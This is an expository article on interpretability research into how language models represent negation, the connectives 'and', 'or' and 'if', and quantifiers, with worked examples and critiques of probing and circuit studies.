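Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value and leaves its other words almost unchanged, so negation is a good test of whether a truth direction tracks truth. A researcher can train a probe on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and then apply it to "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Spain". The probe should score "Paris is not in Spain" higher if it tracks the truth of the whole statement, and "Paris is not in France" higher if it tracks only the truth of the statement being negated.

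A probe that tracks the truth of the whole statement would have an AUROC of 1 on negated statements, and one that tracks the truth of the embedded statement would have an AUROC of 0. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the probe had picked up something unrelated to the truth of negated statements. Accuracy is harder to interpret, because a probe can rank negated statements perfectly and still get only half of them right. This might happen if "not" lowers the probe's output by the same amount for every statement, so that the probe labels them all false. The near-chance accuracy that Levinstein and Herrmann found for Azaria and Mitchell's probe therefore doesn't show why the probe fails on negated statements.

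### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with a second direction. They collected true and false statements on six topics, inserted "not" into each, and recorded the activations at the end of every statement, mainly in a version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions. They approximate each activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

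where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They call t_G the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive truth direction, and choose both to make the approximation as close as possible.

The product τp is the truth value of the statement without any "not". For an affirmative statement, this is the statement's own truth value, and for a negated statement, it is the opposite. So t_P separates statements by whether they would be true without the "not", and puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side.

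Suppose activations had two entries, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 3). A probe trained only on affirmative statements would find the direction t_A = t_G + t_P = (2, 3), which gives these scores:

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along t_A | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
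| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |

Along t_A, the probe is right about both affirmative statements and wrong about both negated ones. Along t_G, it is right about all four.

Finding t_G requires negated statements in the training data. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes the mean difference between true and false statements separately for affirmative and negated statements. In the example, the difference is (4, 6) for affirmative statements and (4, −6) for negated ones. Adding the two gives (8, 0), which points along t_G. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 12), which points along t_P.

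In Llama-3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in versions of Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2. True and false comparisons of numbers separated along t_G but not along t_P, whether they used "larger" or "smaller". The model therefore doesn't seem to represent "smaller" as a negated form of "larger".

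The success of t_G also shows that the model has combined the two properties that determine whether a statement is true, namely whether it contains "not" and whether the embedded statement is true. If we plot these properties on the axes of a graph, the true statements lie at opposite corners of a square and the false ones at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe therefore couldn't find the truth of the whole statement if the activations represented the two properties only separately. The model could have memorised some familiar negated sentences, but it is unlikely to have memorised "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'".

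This is good evidence that the value can be detected. Bürger and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses t_G, but an earlier result suggests that it might. A direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from both affirmative and negated statements about cities changed the models' answers more than one derived from affirmative statements alone. Averaging over both kinds of statement cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

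### Why transfer varies between layers and models

In the two-direction model, a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P, apart from the average μ. Its score on a probe trained on affirmative statements is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

So the probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, and backwards if t_P is longer. In the example, the score is 4 − 9 = −5. If t_P were (0, 1), the score would be 4 − 1 = 3, and the probe would rank them correctly without having been trained on any.

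*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that at layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in activations, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction accounts for more. This would explain why probes on early layers classify negated facts the wrong way round. The model seems to represent whether the city and the country go together first, and to take "not" into account later.

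Generalization to negation may also depend on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported come from the language model rather than the probes, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

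The trend is clear, but a probe with an AUROC of only 0.51 would pass, even though it would misrank 49 out of every 100 pairs of true and false statements. A probe can also fail when the model does have a general truth direction. Bao and colleagues' probes failed on two topics in the chat version of Llama-2-13B, where Bürger and colleagues found both t_G and t_P, so a failure to transfer may just mean that t_P is longer than t_G.

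### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have also tried to use negation to find a truth direction. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no true-or-false labels. It relies on the idea that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and that few features inside a language model other than truth follow this pattern.

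The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call their activations x⁺ and x⁻. Researchers first subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each x⁺ and that of all the "No" texts from each x⁻, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Then they train a probe p, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the sum over all questions of

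[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two outputs sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this loss doesn't single out truth. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term becomes

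[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The second term is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, whatever h is. For instance, let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal:

| Question | h | p for "Yes" | p for "No" | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
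| Are whales fish? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

The probe is perfectly consistent across negation and gets half the answers wrong.

A second proof covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. For any such probe, we can pick some questions and replace both outputs p with 1 − p, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum still differs from 1 by the same amount. The loss stays exactly the same once Farquhar and colleagues correct its second term for a slight bias towards low outputs. We can therefore make the probe give any set of answers by choosing which questions to flip.

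The proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to express them, and training might not find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search fell to 50 per cent, and many runs learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When they instead added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the text. Another method, which looks for the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency, gave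 similar answers to contrast-consistent search, so the consistency condition seems to contribute little even when contrast-consistent search works.

A single rule about negation can't identify truth or the meaning of "not". For 100 questions, the method has 200 texts to label, and there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to label them true or false. Requiring each pair to get opposite labels leaves 2¹⁰⁰, only one of which is entirely correct. The rule excludes the reading in Carnap's problem, on which a statement and its negation can both be false, but it doesn't determine which member of each pair is true. It also holds for pairs without negation, such as "The coin landed heads" and "The coin landed tails" for a coin that certainly landed on one side. One could add more rules, such as one for "and", but Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent other people's beliefs as well, and Alice's opinions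 could satisfy those rules too.

### Looking for an operation

An operation for "not" would have to turn a model's internal state for a statement into its state for the negation. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) looked for such an operation in a recurrent network, an older kind that processes its input one step at a time. The network's two parts, a speaker and a listener, played a game. The speaker received up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and produced a message of 64 numbers. The listener received the objects and the message and had to pick out the targets. The network never received human language, but people had described the same sets of objects with phrases such as "all green objects that are not a triangle".

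To find out what a message meant, Andreas and Klein gave it to the listener together with other scenes and compared the listener's choices with the objects that fitted a human description. They collected pairs of messages f and f′ in which f had the same meaning as some description and f′ the same meaning as its negation. Then they fitted the matrix N that minimises

Σ ‖Nf − f′‖²

When they applied N to new messages, the listener made the choice that negation predicts for 97 per cent of individual objects. Its choices matched the prediction for every object in 81 per cent of scenes, but only 45 per cent of messages matched in every scene tested. Some drop is expected, because a listener with a 3 per cent error rate per object would get a seven-object scene entirely right about 81 per cent of the time if its errors were independent (0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81).

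This comes closer to evidence of composition than a truth probe does, because one matrix works for many descriptions and the listener's behaviour changes as it should under negation. But the researchers constructed N themselves, and nothing shows that the network ever computes f′ from f. Andreas and Klein also leave open what happens when such operations are applied repeatedly. They observed that N roughly mirrors messages across a central point. A perfect mirror applied twice would restore the original message, as a second "not" should, but they didn't test whether N does.

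In 2020, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts tested whether a network applies negation internally. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The man owns a dog" implies "The man owns an animal". Negation reverses the direction, so "The man does not own an animal" implies "The man does not own a dog". A simple algorithm for the task first works out how the two nouns are related, then reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not". The researchers copied the activations that seemed to carry the relation from one pair of sentences into another. If BERT works this way and the second pair contains "not", its answer should be the reverse of what the copied relation would otherwise imply.

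On subsets of the examples, the model's answers changed as the algorithm predicts. This is evidence that the model uses the intermediate state, because the same state leads to opposite answers depending on whether "not" is present. However, the model first needed extra training on such sentences. The algorithm also only checks whether "not" is present, so the result provides little evidence about how the model handles the scope of negation.

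### How language models process "not gas"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed account of negation in larger models. It tested six models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of two answers, one correct with the negation and one correct without it. The models gave the correct answer the higher probability in 92 to 97 per cent of cases without negation, but in only 45 to 58 per cent with it, and produced sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The negation still shifted the odds towards the correct answer in at least 95 per cent of cases, but often not far enough to make it the more probable one.

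Zhou and colleagues traced part of the cause to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. When they stopped the last token from attending to the rest of the prompt in these layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 51 to 68 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, and to between 64 and 69 per cent in the other models. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the starting layer that worked best for each model.

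Zhou and colleagues then asked how the models get from "not gas" to an answer such as "solid". A model could promote all the answers that fit the rest of the prompt and suppress those related to gas, or it could build a new representation of "not gas" that promotes solids and liquids. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention first carries a trace of "not" to the position of the negated word, where a linear classifier can detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Around layer 14, attention carries information from that position to the end of the prompt, and blocking it sharply lowers accuracy on negated prompts. To interpret this information, they converted the attention output into scores for every word in the vocabulary. When the negated phrase was "gas", the output promoted "solid". It promoted "America" for "in Asia" and "inland" for "located near the ocean".

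Another language model judged whether the highest-scoring words were related to the negated phrase. It found at least one related word in more than 80 per cent of examples. In a little over 30 per cent, it found words for the original concept among those most strongly suppressed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models do suppress the original concept, but mainly build a new state. The criterion was lenient, since one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

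Even if they are right, the new state may not mean "not in Asia". A state that promotes "America" might represent a typical alternative to Asia rather than everywhere outside it. A typical alternative is often enough to complete a sentence, so the model may have learned only pairs such as "gas" and "solid". One could test this by telling a model that a city is not in Asia and asking whether it could be in Africa. If the state means "not in Asia", the model should answer "yes", and copying the state into a prompt about another city should produce the same answer.

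*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) provides evidence that some models represent negation in a way that isn't tied to the English word. The study extracted a direction for negation from English sentences and added it to activations or removed it in four languages. Adding it flipped the polarity in 48 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and removing it did so in 77 to 99 per cent. The effects on languages other than English were strongest in two Gemma models and a Qwen model.

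The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traces negation mainly to a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention module) in layers 4 to 6. By the paper's measure, switching these heads off made the model less sensitive to negation on the paper's own test sentences, but slightly more sensitive on an outside collection of 360 sentence pairs. If the heads carried out negation in general, switching them off should have reduced sensitivity on both sets.

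### Double negation and scope

Adding a vector v to an activation can mark a statement as negated, but it doesn't itself reverse the statement's truth value. Adding v twice gives 2v, a stronger mark of negation, whereas a second "not" should cancel the first. Double negation can therefore help distinguish a model that marks statements as negated from one that reverses their truth values.

Behavioural tests suggest that some models have trouble with double negation. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests this with pronouns, which need something to refer to. "There is a key in the chest. It is rusty" makes sense, but "There is no key in the chest. It is rusty" does not. In "It is not true that there is no key in the chest. It is rusty", the two negations cancel and the pronoun has something to refer to again. All the models tested preferred the plain version to the singly negated one,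 but three did not reliably prefer the doubly negated version to the singly negated one. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite preference. This could be because doubly negated sentences are complicated and rare. Adding "in fact" improved most models' results on this comparison, but it also made all of them prefer the singly negated version to the plain one, so the phrase didn't simply help them cancel the negations.

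For truth directions, double negation would separate explanations that agree on simpler sentences. Consider three probes. One reads the truth of the whole statement, another ignores every "not", and a third takes the truth value of "Paris is in France" and reverses it once if "not" occurs anywhere:

| Statement | Whole statement | Ignores "not" | Reverses once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | true | true |
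| Paris is not in France | false | true | false |
| It is not the case that Paris is not in France | true | true | false |

Researchers have to test single and double negations together, because the probe that ignores "not" classifies the double negation correctly by accident. The probe that reverses once would also misclassify "Paris is in France, not in Spain", where "not" applies only to the second half. Bürger and colleagues negated statements by inserting a single "not" that applies to the whole claim, so their general truth direction could correspond to either the first or the third probe.

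## Do "and", "or" and "if" correspond to operations inside models?

"Not" applies to one statement, whereas "and", "or" and "if" join two. Logicians define such connectives with truth tables:

| p | q | p and q | p or q | exactly one of p, q | if p, then q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | true |
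| false | false | false | false | false | true |

The fifth column is the exclusive "or". The last is the material conditional, which elementary logic uses for "if", although English speakers may mean something else by the word.

An internal operation for "and" would have to compute the truth value of "A and B" from the truth values of A and B. Truth directions found using simple statements also separate true compound statements from false ones. But the truth of a compound is so closely correlated with the truth of its parts that a probe can succeed while ignoring the connective.

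### Truth probes on compound statements

Bao and colleagues trained their four types of probe on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on compounds such as "It is the case both that Riga is in Latvia and that Lima is in Chile". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four types scored an AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance, with both "and" and "or". They did better with "and" on three of the six topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words), which may mean that "or" is harder for the model.

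Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, also trained probes on simple statements, then tested them on fourteen other datasets, six with "and", six with "or" and two with miscellaneous claims. They asked the model whether each statement was true and read the activation just before it answered. With a neutral prompt, probes based on the general truth direction averaged 85.6 per cent accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 86.1 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, at the best layer of each. Logistic regression reached 76 and 78 per cent respectively.

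These averages combine the connectives, but Long and colleagues report the models' own answers separately for each one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the neutral prompt. About half the compounds are true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | Simple affirmative statements | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 93 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 95 | 90 |
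| Gemma-2-2B | 96 | 78 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 94 | 81 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 94 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 90 | 55 |

To interpret these results, we need to know how often the parts were true. Both studies use compounds designed by Bürger and colleagues, though Bao and colleagues changed some of the wording. In the "and" statements, each part is true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, independently of the other. In the "or" statements about miscellaneous facts, each part is true with probability 1 − 1/√2. On the other five topics, an "or" statement offers two answers to the same question, for example that a city is in Azerbaijan or that it is in Russia, and at most one of them is right. This gives the following proportions:

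| Test set | Both parts true | Exactly one true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and", all six topics | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| "or", miscellaneous facts | 9% | 41% | 50% |
| "or", the other five topics | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A model that treated "or" as "and" would call every "or" statement on those five topics false and be right half the time. On the miscellaneous facts it would be right 59 per cent of the time, so its average would be about 51 per cent, close to the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But a model that answered "False" to every "or" statement would score 50 per cent, so we would need to look at the individual errors to tell the two apart. An exclusive reading of "or" can't explain the low scores, because it would give the right answer to nearly all these statements.

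### What a probe can achieve without the connective

An AUROC threshold of 0.5 is very lenient for compounds, because a probe that detects only whether the second part is true would pass it for both "and" and "or". Such a probe is plausible because researchers usually take the activation from the end of the statement. Every true "and" statement has a true second part. So do 41 per cent of the false ones, which tie with the true ones, while the other 59 per cent score lower. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.79. For "or" statements, it is 0.75 on the five topics where at most one part is true.

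Even a perfect AUROC for each connective would not show that the probe responds to the connective, as a calculation that neither study makes can show. Score each part +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and add the two scores:

| True parts | Sum | Statement with "and" | Statement with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | true | true |
| First only | 0 | false | true |
| Second only | 0 | false | true |
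| Neither | −2 | false | false |

Among the four "and" statements, the true one has the highest sum, so the AUROC is 1.0. Among the four "or" statements, the false one has the lowest sum, so the AUROC is also 1.0. If we pool all eight, the true statements score 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the false ones score 0, 0, −2 and −2. Of the 16 pairs of a true and a false statement, 12 are in the right order and 4 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. If we keep only the statements with exactly one true part, every score is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. These are the only cases in which "and" and "or" give different results, so a test of the connectives has to compare "and" with "or" directly on these cases.

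Even this comparison isn't enough if a probe can also detect the word. Add 1 to the sum for "or" and subtract 1 for "and". The total is then positive for every true statement and negative for every false one. For instance, an "and" statement with one true part scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A linear probe could thus classify all eight correctly by adding up three separate pieces of information that the model itself never combined. (No such sum works for "not", which is why a general truth direction that covers negated statements is stronger evidence.)

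Replacing "and" with "or" while keeping the parts the same can separate these hypotheses. If the probe adds up separate pieces of information, the swap should change its score by the same amount whatever the parts are. If it detects the truth of the whole statement, the swap should raise the score when exactly one part is true and leave it unchanged when both parts are true or both are false. This test requires "or" statements with two true parts, which are missing from five of the six topics.

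Long and colleagues' probes averaged 85.6 per cent, which is weak evidence that they respond to more than the sum of the parts. A probe that used only the sum and a fixed threshold would have to treat all statements with one true part alike, so it would get many of the "and" statements or many of the "or" statements wrong. Even if it classified the miscellaneous claims perfectly, its average over the fourteen datasets could not exceed about 82 per cent, assuming each dataset counts equally. But the probes may also have picked up the word "and" or "or". Long and colleagues standardised the activations too, and if they did this separately for each dataset, the threshold was not fixed.

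Bürger and colleagues subtract each dataset's average activation before counting the truth directions, and they find that including "and" and "or" statements doesn't raise the number of important directions above two. The sum of the parts would give the same result, because after this subtraction it is above zero for true statements and below zero for false ones, with either connective. They did find some evidence of structure specific to compounds. After they removed both truth directions from the activations, a probe trained on simple statements about cities failed on other topics, but a probe also trained on "and" statements about cities worked on compounds about other topics, including those with "or". This structure accounts for little of the variation, and nobody has shown what it represents.

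### Combining two messages into one

For evidence of composition, we can return to Andreas and Klein's speaker and listener network. As they had done for "not", they fitted a matrix M for each of "and" and "or", this time to minimise

Σ ‖Mf + Mf′ − f″‖²

where f and f′ are the messages for two descriptions and f″ is the message for the combined description. They tested the resulting messages on the listener in the same way as before. As a baseline, they predicted that the listener would choose only objects exactly like one of the original targets.

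| Operation | Individual objects | All objects in a scene | All scenes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| "or" | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| Baseline for "or" | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| "and" | 90% | 56% | 37% |
| Baseline for "and" | 81% | 19% | 1% |

The operations for "and" and "or" clearly work to some extent, but they get fewer whole scenes right than the operation for "not", which got 81 per cent right. Andreas and Klein conclude that "and" and "or" have counterparts in the network that a linear map doesn't approximate well everywhere.

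A linear map can't be exact, because "green and green" and "green or green" both mean the same as "green". If each meaning had only one message f, both matrices would have to satisfy Mf + Mf = f, so each M would halve every message. "And" and "or" would then both be the average of the two messages, and the listener could not tell them apart. In practice the listener can interpret different messages in the same way, so approximate maps are possible. But a network that combined meanings exactly would need a nonlinear step, and the experiment didn't look for one.

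### Exclusive "or" in activations

A probe can read most connectives even if the model doesn't combine the features itself. Suppose a model represents two features a and b along separate directions, each with value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The sum a + b is above 1.5 only if both are present, and above 0.5 if at least one is, so a linear probe can read "a and b" and "a or b" from the activations. It can also read the material conditional "if a then b", because b − a is below −0.5 only if a is present and b is absent. It can't read the exclusive "or" from these two features alone, because no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones, as we saw with "not".

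A probe that detects the exclusive "or" (XOR) of two features therefore seems to be evidence that the model has computed something further. But Rohin Shah, who worked with Farquhar on the experiments with "Banana" and "Shed", claimed that models tend to represent the XOR of two features linearly even when they have no obvious use for it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Samuel Marks writes that he thought this claim implausible and ran experiments to refute it, but found that Shah was right. Shah doesn't claim that it always holds, since a model short of space might use only two dimensions for the two features.

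The exclusive "or" becomes readable as soon as the model stores any third quantity that isn't just a weighted sum of a and b. If it stores "a and b" along its own direction, for example, we can write

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a and b)

and a linear probe can compute the right-hand side. The same three directions are enough to read all 16 truth functions of two statements.

One suggestion from the discussion is that the third quantity arises by accident. Models represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. Suppose two neurons both respond to a with strength 1 when b is absent, but with strengths 0.9 and 0.7 when b is also present. The difference in their responses is 0.2 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so it carries "a and b" even though the model does not use it.

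Alternatively, models may compute exclusive "or"s because they are useful. Marks's post raises the problem that a model doesn't have room to compute and store all possible exclusive "or"s. Their number, including those that combine more than two features, doubles with every added feature, so 20 features give about a million. This isn't a problem if exclusive "or"s arise by accident, or if models combine features only in pairs.

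Either way, a successful probe for a connective's truth table is weak evidence that the model has an operation for that connective. The result also makes it harder to explain why probes generalise. If b never varies in the training data, a probe for a can't distinguish a from a XOR b. Similarly, a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Marks considers whether basic features vary more strongly in the activations than their combinations, so that probes usually find the basic features first, but says it isn't obvious why this would be true.

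### A circuit that follows rules

*A Implies B* (2024) studies the computation rather than the truth signal. It looks for a circuit, a set of components that work together on a task, in three language models that solve small logic problems. A typical problem gives the rules "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", states that P is true, Q is false and S is true, and asks whether R is true. After a few worked examples, the models write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, here that P is true. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which the study analysed only on rules with "or", got about 70 and 83 per cent of the proofs right. Gemma-2-27B got 86 per cent right on problems with "and" as well as "or".

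The study focuses on the first word of the proof, which depends on the question, the rules and the facts. If the question is about T instead of R, the proof should begin with S instead of P. Copying activations between two runs with different questions therefore shows which components shift the model from one first word towards the other.

In Gemma-2-9B this identifies 13 attention heads, in four groups that work in sequence. The first group finds the rule whose conclusion is the letter in the question. One of its heads puts more than 85 per cent of its attention on that conclusion. The second group moves the information to the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write. The third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the letter to write. To check that these heads are enough, the study fixed all the other heads at their activations from a run with the other question.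 The 13 heads alone recovered 94 per cent of the model's preference for the correct first word. Without the third group, 17 per cent remained, and without any one of the other groups, the model preferred the wrong word.

This is good evidence of use, but it doesn't show that Gemma-2-9B applies "or". When the rule always contains "or" and one of its premises is true, the right first word is always a true premise, which a model can pick out without reading the connective.

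The experiment on Gemma-2-27B is more informative because it swaps "or" for "and". P is true and Q is false, so "P or Q" is true but "P and Q" is false. With "or", the proof should begin with P, which is enough to make the rule apply. With "and", it should begin with Q, because Q's falsehood stops the rule from applying. The swap revealed two heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule and strongly influence the heads that determine the letter. The connective therefore affects which fact the model selects, in the way its meaning requires.

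The analysis of this model was less thorough and leaves open a simpler explanation. The first premise was always the true one, so the heads might have made the model name the first premise after "or" and the second after "and". One could test this by making P false and Q true. If the heads carry out the logical operations, the model should then name Q after "or" and P after "and". The operations should also work on statements about cities or chemical symbols, where the model has to recall the facts instead of reading them in the prompt.

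The study also trained three-layer networks on these problems. The networks were almost always right, but they didn't divide the computation into separate stages, and a linear probe could already decode part of the answer from their second layer. The larger models did most of the computation only after reading the question. Networks can therefore draw the same inferences in different ways, so a circuit found in one model may not show how another handles "or".

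### Is "if" a truth function or a rule of inference?

One can treat "if p, then q" as a statement with a truth value, or as permission to infer q from p. The two often lead to the same answers. On the material reading, q is true whenever "if p, then q" and p are both true, so the inference is valid. But one can infer q from p without computing a truth value for the conditional.

The circuits in *A Implies B* support only the second treatment. The problems present "S implies T" as a rule to apply, and the model is never asked whether the rule is true. The attention heads start from the conclusion in the question, find the matching rule and look up its premises. Some of the heads that find the rule also attend to the word "implies", but the study didn't replace it with another word, so we don't know what the word contributes. A model might treat "S, therefore T" or "T because of S" the same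 way.

Testing inference in the opposite direction would help. Suppose the rule is "S implies T", the model is told that T is false, and the question is whether S is true. On the material reading, S must be false, because otherwise the rule would have a true premise and a false conclusion. The heads locate a rule by matching its conclusion to the letter in the question, so they would find nothing here, because S is a premise. A model that answers correctly must use another mechanism, and researchers could then check whether it uses the same state for the rule in both directions.

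Even a model that understands "if" perfectly might not follow the truth table, because the material conditional doesn't fit ordinary English very well. Suppose somebody rolls a fair die and says "If it landed on an even number, it landed on six". The material conditional is false only for two and four, so its probability is 2/3. Most people would say the probability is 1/3, since six is one of three even numbers. The philosopher Ernest Adams argued in the 1960s that our confidence in an ordinary conditional, as opposed to one with "would have", is the conditional probability

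P(q | p) = P(p and q) / P(p)

which is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3 here. David Lewis proved in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no way of assigning propositions to conditionals makes their probability always equal to this number. Some philosophers conclude that such conditionals express no proposition and are neither true nor false.

If they are right, "If it landed on an even number, it landed on six" has no truth value for a truth probe to detect. Researchers could still look for the effect of "if" on the model's other states. They could tell the model to suppose that the number was even, read its confidence that the number was six, and check whether the same state causes its answer when asked how likely the conditional is. An answer of 1/3 would favour Adams's account, and 2/3 would favour the material conditional.

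## Are "every", "some" and "most" represented inside models?

Connectives join whole statements, but "every", "some" and "most" relate two descriptions, such as "is a key" and "is in the chest". Linguists call such words quantifiers, and generalized quantifier theory treats them as relations between sets. Let A be the set of keys and B the set of things in the chest:

- "Every key is in the chest" is true if A is a subset of B.
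- "Some key is in the chest" is true if at least one thing is in both A and B.
- "Most keys are in the chest" is true if |A ∩ B| > |A ∖ B|, which means that more keys are in the chest than elsewhere.

Suppose a house contains five objects and we check them one at a time:

| Object | Key? | In the chest? | "Some key" | "Every key" | Keys in the chest minus keys elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
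| Brass key | yes | yes | true | undecided | 1 |
| Iron key | yes | no | true | false | 0 |
| Coin | no | yes | true | false | 0 |
| Silver key | yes | yes | true | false | 1 |
| Lamp | no | no | true | false | 1 |

The final difference is above zero, so most keys are in the chest. A single key in the chest settles "some", and a single key elsewhere settles "every". For "most" we need a running count, so a system that checks objects in this way has to store more than a yes or a no. (English speakers often use "some" to suggest "not all". *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "some and possibly all" from "some but not all", and experimenters need to decide which they are testing.)

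### Why checking each object is not enough

"Every key is in the chest" means that every object is in the chest if it is a key. "Some key is in the chest" means that at least one object is both a key and in the chest. But we can't paraphrase "Most keys are in the chest" as a claim that most objects meet some condition of this kind. Suppose a house contains three keys and 97 lamps, and no lamp is in the chest. Any condition that we build from "is a key" and "is in the chest" using "not", "and", "or" or "if" holds for all 97 lamps or for none of them. The lamps alone therefore determine whether most objects meet the condition, but moving a single key can change whether most keys are in the chest.

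We could instead list the combinations of keys that make up a majority. With three keys there are three pairs, but with seven keys there are 35 groups of four. The list changes with the number of keys, even though the meaning of "most" doesn't.

"Every" raises a different difficulty. As Russell pointed out, a list of particular cases establishes a claim about every case only if the list is complete. Suppose a text says that the brass, iron and silver keys are in the chest. A model that treated "every key" as an "and" over the keys mentioned so far would conclude that every key is in the chest whether the text said the house had exactly three keys or at least three, but the conclusion is guaranteed only if there are exactly three.

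### Which quantifiers are easy to learn?

A quantifier is upward monotone if enlarging the second set keeps a true statement true, and downward monotone if shrinking that set does. "Every key is in the chest" implies "Every key is in the house", so "every" is upward monotone. "No key is in the house" implies "No key is in the chest", so "no" is downward monotone. The same distinction applies to the first set. "Every" is downward monotone there, because "Every key is in the chest" implies "Every brass key is in the chest".

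A quantifier is conservative if only the members of the first set matter:

Q(A, B) if and only if Q(A, A ∩ B)

"Every key is in the chest" means the same as "Every key is a key in the chest". "Only" doesn't work this way. "Only keys are keys in the chest" is trivially true, but "Only keys are in the chest" is false if there is a coin in there. (Some linguists don't count "only" as a quantifier of this kind.)

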